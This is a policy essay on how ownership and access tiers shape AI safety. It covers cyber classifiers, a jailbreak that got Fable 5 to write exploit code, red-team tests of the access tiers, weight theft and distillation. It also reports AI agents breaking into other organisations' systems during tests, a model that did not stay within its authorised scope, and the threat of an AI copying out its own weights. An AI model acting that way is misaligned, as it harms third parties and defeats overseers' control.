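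Public shareholders can't have forced this change, because Anthropic didn't have any yet. It filed confidentially for its listing about four months later, so its leaders may have had future investors in mind. But the company had loosened a commitment earlier. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having defined the fourth level as promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level.

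Anthropic dropped the pledge even though the Long-Term Benefit Trust existed throughout. The Trust may have been too weak to prevent this, or the trustees may have accepted Kaplan's argument, which is a serious one. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, the marginal risk of Anthropic's own release is small. Suppose that release raised the chance of a $500 billion disaster by only 0.2 percentage points. The added expected harm would be $1 billion, and even an owner who gave full weight to everyone's losses would release for a $3 billion profit. Every other developer can use the same argument, though, which is why Anthropic wants industry-wide rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks competitive pressure partly explains the change, and reports that many outsiders see it as a broken promise.

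Half a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their training after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Fortune (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

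OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have quite different owners, but all three held something back within a few months, which suggests a common cause. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee and Anthropic's Trust don't explain Meta's decision, since Meta has neither and Zuckerberg controls most of its votes. The break-ins are an obvious possible cause of the two training pauses. Some people in the industry instead credited *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Dario Amodei signed it. Fortune quotes a commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the pauses as a possible success for the letter but wished they had come before the incidents.

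Profit could also explain much of this. A model that exceeds its authorised scope is a poor product, since a business can't trust it with customer records or payments. The purely selfish company in Shavell's model might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and another break-in could have cost it more than a few months of lost sales. Zuckerberg's statement about Muse is a company's description of its own motives, and developers delay products for many reasons. These cases show that commercially ambitious owners will accept delays, but they reveal little about what the same owners would do if a model worked well for customers and was dangerous mainly to everyone else.

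Anthropic's prospectus suggests how it would approach that choice. Amodei called in September for developers to slow down, but Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't do so alone. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic told investors in a draft that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was necessary to stay competitive. The company released two new versions of its Claude models on 9 November, a day before it published its price range. Amodei's preference for caution has not so far led Anthropic to slow down by itself, though this is consistent with his call if he believes that only a joint slowdown would help.

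Computing contracts may make a pause harder for any owner. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* listed what Anthropic owed according to its draft prospectus, including $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and $161.2 billion for leases connected with Broadcom. These four sums make up about 80% of the $518 billion total, and Anthropic must pay nearly all of them whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's commitments now total roughly $900 billion, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of that, roughly a quarter, depends on conditions or can be terminated.

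The Common Dreams piece argues that fixed computing contracts and the quarterly expectations of public shareholders give Anthropic a powerful incentive against any pause, even one that its own safety researchers recommend. Suppose a three-month delay would lose Anthropic $4 billion in sales and leave $3 billion of computing unused. The delay would cost $1 billion if Anthropic could cancel the computing, but the full $4 billion if the contract were fixed.

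The incentive does run in this direction, but it is probably weaker than this suggests. The contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for chips, but it can still decide what to run on them. Anthropic says computing is scarce, so if it postponed a launch, it could use the capacity to serve existing models or do safety research. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash on hand before the listing, against $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Leaving aside salaries and other costs, that cash could have covered nearly two years of payments at that rate with no revenue. The contracts would put much more pressure on Anthropic if its revenue fell for a long time.

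These deals are also weak evidence about the effects of ownership. Anthropic signed the original $518 billion of deals as a private company with the Trust in place, because it expected to need the computing. A foundation or government that wanted to build the same models would need similar amounts of computing, and suppliers would ask for similar terms.

Anthropic may soon provide a test of how a stock market listing affects safety. It warned in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Additional safety requirements would then take effect, just after millions of people had acquired an interest in its share price.

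### Evidence from other industries

We can't isolate the effect of ownership using the AI record, because there are so few developers and so many things change at once. Other industries have hundreds or thousands of comparable sites, only some of which changed owners.

The most troubling results come from American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues, 2024) used the records of individual Medicare patients to estimate that ownership by private-equity firms, which buy companies to run and later resell them, raised mortality by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. The homes took in healthier patients after the sale, so a simple comparison of death rates would be misleading. The estimate instead relies on how far patients lived from different homes, which influences where they go but should not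 otherwise affect their survival.

Most American nursing homes operate for profit, so the study mainly shows that one kind of profit-seeking owner can be more dangerous than another. Residents are often frail and find it hard to judge their care or leave, so an owner can spend less on nurses without losing much business. AI customers can switch more easily, and they notice when a model gets worse at its work. But the victims of a cyberattack or pathogen built with AI may never have been customers, and they have even less influence over the developer than residents have over a nursing home.

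Private equity doesn't harm safety everywhere. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found a large and lasting fall in injury rates at the workplaces of listed American companies after such buyouts. One possible reason is that managers no longer had to satisfy the stock market every quarter. If so, the finding is a mild reason for concern about Anthropic's move towards public ownership, although the founders' votes shield its managers from much of that pressure.

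Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI because a single accident could harm many outsiders. Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold almost half of America's 103 reactors to independent companies that competed to sell electricity. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same period. It found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales, although many people had feared the new owners would neglect it, and that it improved on some measures. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that the sales and accompanying mergers were associated with a 10% gain in operating efficiency, mostly through fewer and shorter shutdowns.

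These two findings are consistent. A reactor that shuts down after a fault earns nothing, so an owner who profits from each hour of operation has good reason to prevent faults. AI developers have the same incentive where a failure interrupts their service or drives customers away, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. They have less incentive to prevent misuse, since a model that helps a criminal will keep serving everyone else. The reactors also had federal inspectors before and after the sales, whereas no American agency licenses frontier models or inspects them as closely. Studies of routine faults are also little help in estimating the risk of meltdowns, which are too rare to count. Likewise, even if Anthropic and Meta published every minor incident they had, those records would be little help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

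Other research looks at a company's finances rather than its ownership. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable carriers tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. Weak finances might lead an airline to cut maintenance, but bad management could also cause both the losses and the accidents. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) addressed this problem by studying companies whose cash flow had changed suddenly. Injury rates rose with debt and after losses of cash, and fell after windfalls.

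I expect this pattern to carry over to AI more readily than the ownership results, because most companies can easily postpone safety spending and save money before any resulting accidents happen.

 

Anthropic describes such a temptation in its draft prospectus, which says that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on the company's safety investments are unclear. The company reports that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. If Anthropic's revenue fell short of its fixed payments, safety's share would be one of the easiest things to cut, regardless of who controlled the company.

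## How do developers decide who may use their strongest models?

A developer that fears misuse of a powerful model can sell a restricted version to the public and give a less restricted one to people it has vetted. This arrangement is called trusted access. Anthropic and OpenAI both use it for their strongest models, mainly because the models have become very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

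The idea of restricting access goes back to GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in stages and the full one that November. The staged release gave OpenAI time to watch for abuse, but no control over GPT-2 once it was published. In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and let approved users send requests to the model through an API.

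*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name. Under structured access, people can use a system but never get enough information to rebuild or alter it. The developer limits who may use it and for what, and keeps the weights so that users can't remove those limits. Shevlane argued that publishing only part of a system doesn't work, because people get either too little to use it or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they published it without the code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole system.

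### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which has classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

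Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic gave it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April so that organisations responsible for critical software could search that software for flaws. The company can also lift safeguards one subject at a time. It planned to let a small number of biologists use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

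Anthropic keeps all requests to these models for 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, a burglar could ask about the lock, the alarm and the guard's schedule in three separate conversations that each look harmless. Some businesses don't want a supplier to hold their data, so Anthropic is testing a system that runs the same checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

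### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Requests about software range from clearly harmless ones, such as fixing a broken button on a website, through ambiguous ones, such as looking for security flaws in some code, to requests to build a working attack. If the classifiers started blocking exactly where the danger begins, any small error or trick would let something dangerous through. Anthropic therefore starts blocking earlier and calls this extra range a safety margin.

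The margin also affects how much a jailbreak achieves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a minor jailbreak as one that gets the model to answer a request inside the margin, where the request is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one dangerous thing, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a range of them. Before the launch, outside testers working for rewards spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

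Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Their report led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models until 1 July. When Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company concluded that the technique had got no further than the safety margin.

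Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious such a finding was. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and proposed four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique unlocks.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
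- Discoverability: how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique scores very low on capability gain. A prompt would score high on all four criteria if anyone could find it on a public forum and it unlocked, on the first try, many kinds of attack beyond what other models could do. The scores can change quickly, since a single post can make an obscure technique widely known. The June proposal also had no rule for combining the scores, so two people could agree on all four and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model. The companies named as drafting it all sell or host AI models and would lose money from a withdrawal, so governments have good reason to check the scoring themselves.

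Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

### What a classifier costs and what vetting changes

Most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer from earlier, receives 1,000,000 requests, and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the rest. It therefore blocks 99 harmful requests and 19,998 harmless ones (2% of 999,900), so about 202 of every 203 blocked requests are harmless.

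If Tarn widened its safety margin so that the classifier caught 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly blocked 5% of the rest, it would block 49,995 harmless requests. That is about 30,000 more than with the narrower margin, to stop an average of 0.9 more harmful requests. The wider margin might be worth it if the extra harmful request would have shut down a hospital, but not if it would have defaced a website.

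These mistakes fall mostly on people who work in security, because their ordinary requests look like an attacker's. Suppose 15,000 of the 19,998 wrongly blocked requests come from security teams. If Tarn checks who these people are and switches the classifier off for them, 4,998 wrong blocks remain. If one of the 100 harmful requests comes from a stolen vetted account, about two harmful requests get through instead of one, a small increase in exchange for 15,000 fewer mistakes. But if Tarn vets carelessly and ten of the harmful requests come from vetted accounts, about 11 get through, so once Tarn has switched off the classifier for some users, its vetting matters more than the classifier's accuracy.

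Vetting also makes it harder to keep trying. If each harmful request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Tarn could close any account after three blocked requests, which would cut the attacker's chance to about 3% per account. But a harmless user who made 100 requests would have a 32% chance of losing their account too, and the attacker could simply open another. A person whose identity Tarn has checked can't come back so easily. (Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that works once will often work again.)

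A developer can also reduce wrong blocks by training a classifier that better distinguishes the two kinds of request. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1, and says that its safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Developers also face commercial pressure to reduce blocks, whether or not they are necessary. The founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

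### The tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger, three-tier Cyber Verification Program, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak.

| Users | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Classifiers block most security work | Standard safeguards |
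| Vetted defenders, including some individuals | Defense Access: investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking for flaws | Daybreak Blue: fewer refusals on some models |
| Vetted organisations that test defences by attacking them | Red Team Access: authorised break-in tests | Daybreak Red: fewer refusals on more models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| A small, specially approved group | Specialized Access: tests on power grids, flight systems and the like | GPT-6 Cyber |

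OpenAI has been stricter with GPT-6 Astra than with its weaker models. When it announced the release in September, it gave the model's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but that OpenAI wouldn't name the companies. According to OpenAI, organisations approved for Daybreak Red now get fewer refusals from Astra, while most others still get the standard safeguards. OpenAI requires Daybreak Red approval for all use of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

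Anthropic mostly gives vetted users versions of its existing models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI does this too, but it also trains separate models for security work. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that can find unknown flaws and combine several exploits into one attack.

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that proves its owner is the one logging in). OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to meet these requirements or lose access. Users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test. The looser safeguards apply only after a user turns them on, and API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from an approved internet address.

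Anthropic tested its access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage cyberattacks, five times each. With the public safeguards, classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and 34 succeeded. That 68% success rate is nearly the same as the 67.6% the model achieves without any safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

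Anthropic says these results give it confidence that it can share such skills safely. The results show that the public safeguards work against someone who isn't trying to evade them. But they also show that the classifiers barely restrict this kind of attack by a Red Team customer, although Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware. Anthropic relies mainly on vetting, monitoring and its power to cut customers off to protect against dishonest ones in that tier.

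### Who is left out

People without special access can use Anthropic's public models to review their own code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. For much other security work, they have to apply for access. Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and has an appeals process.

Small security firms can apply for both companies' programmes, but they may struggle to build a business on them. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak users resell access or build it into products for their own customers. A start-up that wants to sell a tool for finding flaws automatically has to go through a separate partner programme. OpenAI presents that programme as a way for organisations to benefit without running their own AI security operation, which helps a small manufacturer that would rather hire an expert but does less for a start-up that wants to sell its own expertise.

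Access tiers designed for people who protect or test particular systems suit academic researchers poorly. A university's security team can get Defense Access, but individual researchers can't currently apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier. A lone academic who wants to measure how well Mythos carries out a full attack would therefore have to persuade an eligible organisation to take part. Fable's classifiers also block most biology research tasks. Biologists with approval can use Mythos instead, but others get answers from an older model. These programmes mainly offer permission to use the models, whereas Shevlane hoped structured access would let academics examine the inner workings of private models without receiving a copy.

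Access is also unequal between countries. Glasswing began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Attackers can reach power grids and hospitals in the remaining countries too, although 15 countries is a lot for a new programme.

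Foreign defenders also depend on the US government. After the June suspension, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to American organisations that the government had approved, while it was still negotiating over partners abroad. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access. A Brazilian grid operator that wants to use Anthropic's model to test its own network may therefore need approval from both. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that in December Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted American public-sector security teams on a government cloud.

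### Defenders and incumbents

Restricting access to a model can favour defenders because attackers work faster. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. A defender has to confirm a flaw, write a fix, test it and get it onto every affected machine, which can take weeks. If both sides got the model on the same day, many attackers would finish first. Earlier access gives defenders a head start that lasts until attackers get a similar model. OpenAI says in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it wants to equip trusted defenders before attackers use AI on a large scale.

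With their head start, Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total have so far been rated critical or high severity. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm says would once have taken a larger team months.

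The partners counted these flaws themselves, though, and unwire.hk notes that Anthropic hasn't published how many they have fixed. Attackers can still exploit any that remain unfixed. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. The figures also don't show how many of the flaws attackers would have exploited if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April. They show that early access is useful to defenders, but not that everyone else had to wait.

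The opposing argument is that these programmes let AI companies choose the winners in the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all supply Anthropic and own some of its stock, got into Glasswing. Access can give a firm a substantial advantage. Help Net Security reports a claim that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos 5.2 found for a security firm had escaped every other frontier model the firm tried. Anthropic didn't name the firm, but if that result is typical, a competitor without Mythos would miss such flaws however skilled its staff.

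A defender of restriction can answer that half the world relies on the big companies' software, so leaving those companies out would have hurt their small customers most. The developers also don't simply sell exemptions. Anthropic charges the same standard price for Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI says that no purchase or contract guarantees access to Daybreak. Anthropic has also started offering free scans to open-source projects and set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Business customers outside its verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code.

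These measures help people who need safer software, and they address much of the complaint about unequal protection. But they do little for firms that sell security tools. Claude Security competes with those firms' products, and Anthropic still decides whether the firms may use the best model to compete.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in technology companies. He replied that developers could let someone else decide who gets access, or that governments could regulate those decisions. The joint reviews for Specialized Access are a step in that direction. They may reassure an American start-up that worries about favouritism, but they are less reassuring to the Brazilian grid operator. An independent body that heard appeals under published rules would do more for both, and it need not make the models easier for criminals to get.

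### Customers with the wrong owner

A customer that has a legitimate purpose and passes every identity check can still lose access because of who owns it. Anthropic didn't offer its services in China, but Chinese groups kept using them through subsidiaries in other countries. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the company operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that the law in places like China can force such businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

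Anthropic's ownership threshold is easy to apply, but it measures control poorly. A Singapore software firm loses access if a Chinese group owns 60% of it, but keeps access if the group owns 45% and small investors hold the rest, even though the group could probably still choose the firm's directors. The founders' share at Anthropic also shows that ownership and control can differ widely. The rule also harms employees and customers who have no connection with the Chinese state. Anthropic could instead investigate who controls each company, but this would be slow, and determined groups would hide their control.

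The restriction also gives customers and influence to Anthropic's competitors. Free Malaysia Today notes that the absence of American services from China has encouraged the growth of Chinese models, such as those from Alibaba and Baidu. Anthropic has to weigh this loss against the harm the restriction prevents today.

OpenAI is in a dispute with Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, over access to OpenAI's models. After SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access and proposed 12 November as the date.

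A developer could have a security reason for such a cut-off, because a coding tool sends huge numbers of requests and its new owner could use the answers for distillation. But the developer would also have a commercial reason to refuse a competitor's subsidiary, even if the risk were negligible. A programmer who used OpenAI's models through Cursor would be no more dangerous after the sale than before it. If OpenAI cut off Cursor, she could switch to Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and OpenAI would gain a direct customer at its competitor's expense.

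## Can access stay limited once a model can be copied or published?

Trusted access works only while the people a developer turns away can't get the model, or one nearly as good, somewhere else. But someone could steal the weights and get the whole model at once. A competitor could copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Or a competitor could develop a similar model independently and publish the weights, which would make much of the developer's vetting pointless even though nobody had copied its model.

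### Theft and the five security levels

Weights are hard to protect because an attacker can reach them in many ways. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods, from stolen passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which attackers a system can probably stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out draft requirements for the highest level, and the examples in the last row of the table come from that draft.

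| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step logins; a record of who opened which files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on guarded servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard |
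| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; two people to approve critical steps |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. SL4 should stop operations that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attacker as having the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, and being able to spend years and up to $1 billion. They also treat a misbehaving AI that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, although their first draft has no measures specific to this threat.

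Limiting how fast data can leave works because a frontier model is far bigger than its answers. Suppose Tarn's weights take up 2 terabytes and the only line out of the building carries 100 kilobytes a second. The line can carry about 30 pages of plain text every second, but a thief would need 231 days to send the weights. The limit would also force Tarn to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to spread one training run across several sites.

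The SL5 draft describes a network for training, research and internal use that has no connection to the internet. A developer could therefore protect a model this way if only its own staff use it. To sell the model as an online service, the developer would presumably have to keep another copy on internet-connected machines, where a thief would have more ways to reach it.

Outsiders can't easily tell which security level a developer has reached, because publishing the details of its defences would help attackers. Its stated aims give some idea, though they are weaker evidence than an audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard that Anthropic then applied at its third safety level. The company wanted to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods.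 That list roughly matches SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against thieves working for states, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. It rewrote the policy in February 2026.

SL5 seems out of reach for now. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt it within six months of deciding to. Today's chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the computer's main processor to keep the model's memory private, and commercial chips aren't guaranteed to withstand physical attack. OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic contributed to the draft, which shows interest in the goal but not that either company is close to it.

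As of 2024, RAND counted one known leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably a second. In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA appeared online after Meta had given it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4. An employee of a customer with early access had posted it. Both leaks began with someone outside the company who already had a copy. Meta and Mistral could have prevented them by sending outside users the model's answers instead of its files, but better network security would not have helped.

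The podcast host Rob Wiblin went much further in November 2026, saying it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. He gave no evidence for this allegation. But the short length of RAND's list is not very reassuring either, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of major state operations they know of.

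### Distillation

A distiller sends a model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Suppose a competitor sends Tarn 2 million requests and gets back 1,000 tokens each time (a token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of a word). If Tarn charges $20 per million tokens, the competitor has paid $40,000 for 2 billion tokens of training material, a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop a leading model from scratch. The competitor still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it, and that model will improve mainly at the kinds of task the questions covered.

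There is far more public information about distillation than about theft. In September 2026 the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that by mid-2026 Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

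These accusations come from one government, which has an interest in making them against a rival country's companies. But they are specific enough for the American developers to compare them with their own records. Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already made similar complaints, and American companies have begun to share information about suspected campaigns. Large-scale distillation by Chinese companies is therefore fairly well established.

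Other parts of the case are less certain. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, but they don't claim to have observed this. They argue that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of distilled data, but that doesn't show how good its model would have been without the data. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes the same uncertainty about Moonshot's Kimi K3, a strong model that alarmed Washington in July. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

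American officials and some lawyers also disagree about what to call distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in an April memo, TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'* reports. He and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, later called the practice stealing. But distillation is a standard training technique, and the developer keeps everything it had. A company that lies about its location to open an account has broken the developer's terms of use, but Henderson and Lemley noted that those terms don't bind a company that finds the model's answers on a public website.

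Developers can make distillation harder. The agencies suggest watching for accounts that run continuously or groups of accounts that act together. A developer can then shorten the reasoning it shows to a suspected distiller, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling its owner. But an honest business that runs an automated system overnight can look much the same, and might pay for the best model while receiving a weaker one.

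The distillers also get around account checks by using resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide which country a request comes from. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, buying other people's conversations with a model is especially hard to stop. The buyer never sends the developer a request, so there is no account to close. Martindale also reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to hold back Chinese models.

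### How far behind are open-weight models?

Even if nobody stole or distilled anything, competitors would keep catching up. A developer can lock away the file that holds a model's weights, but a later RAND report concludes that the know-how behind them is far harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A shortage of chips is mainly what slows Chinese developers. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, in leaked remarks to investors, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000.

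Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It combines many test results into a single score for each model. It then measures the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model, and counting the time since then.

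The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch estimates each score many times from resampled test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of those estimates. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on 18 November. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April the following year, so Kimi was at least five months behind by the stricter rule.

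Epoch thinks its estimate may still be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private testers run open models through outside hosts, which may lower their scores. Epoch also can't score models that developers keep to themselves.

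In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first has 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, that range from novice to expert level. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the second, models attack a simulated network from start to finish. The attack AISI reports in most detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

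AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI trusts the attack simulations less than the separate tasks because it has only a few simulations. The simulations also have no active defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended bank's systems. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than it measured.

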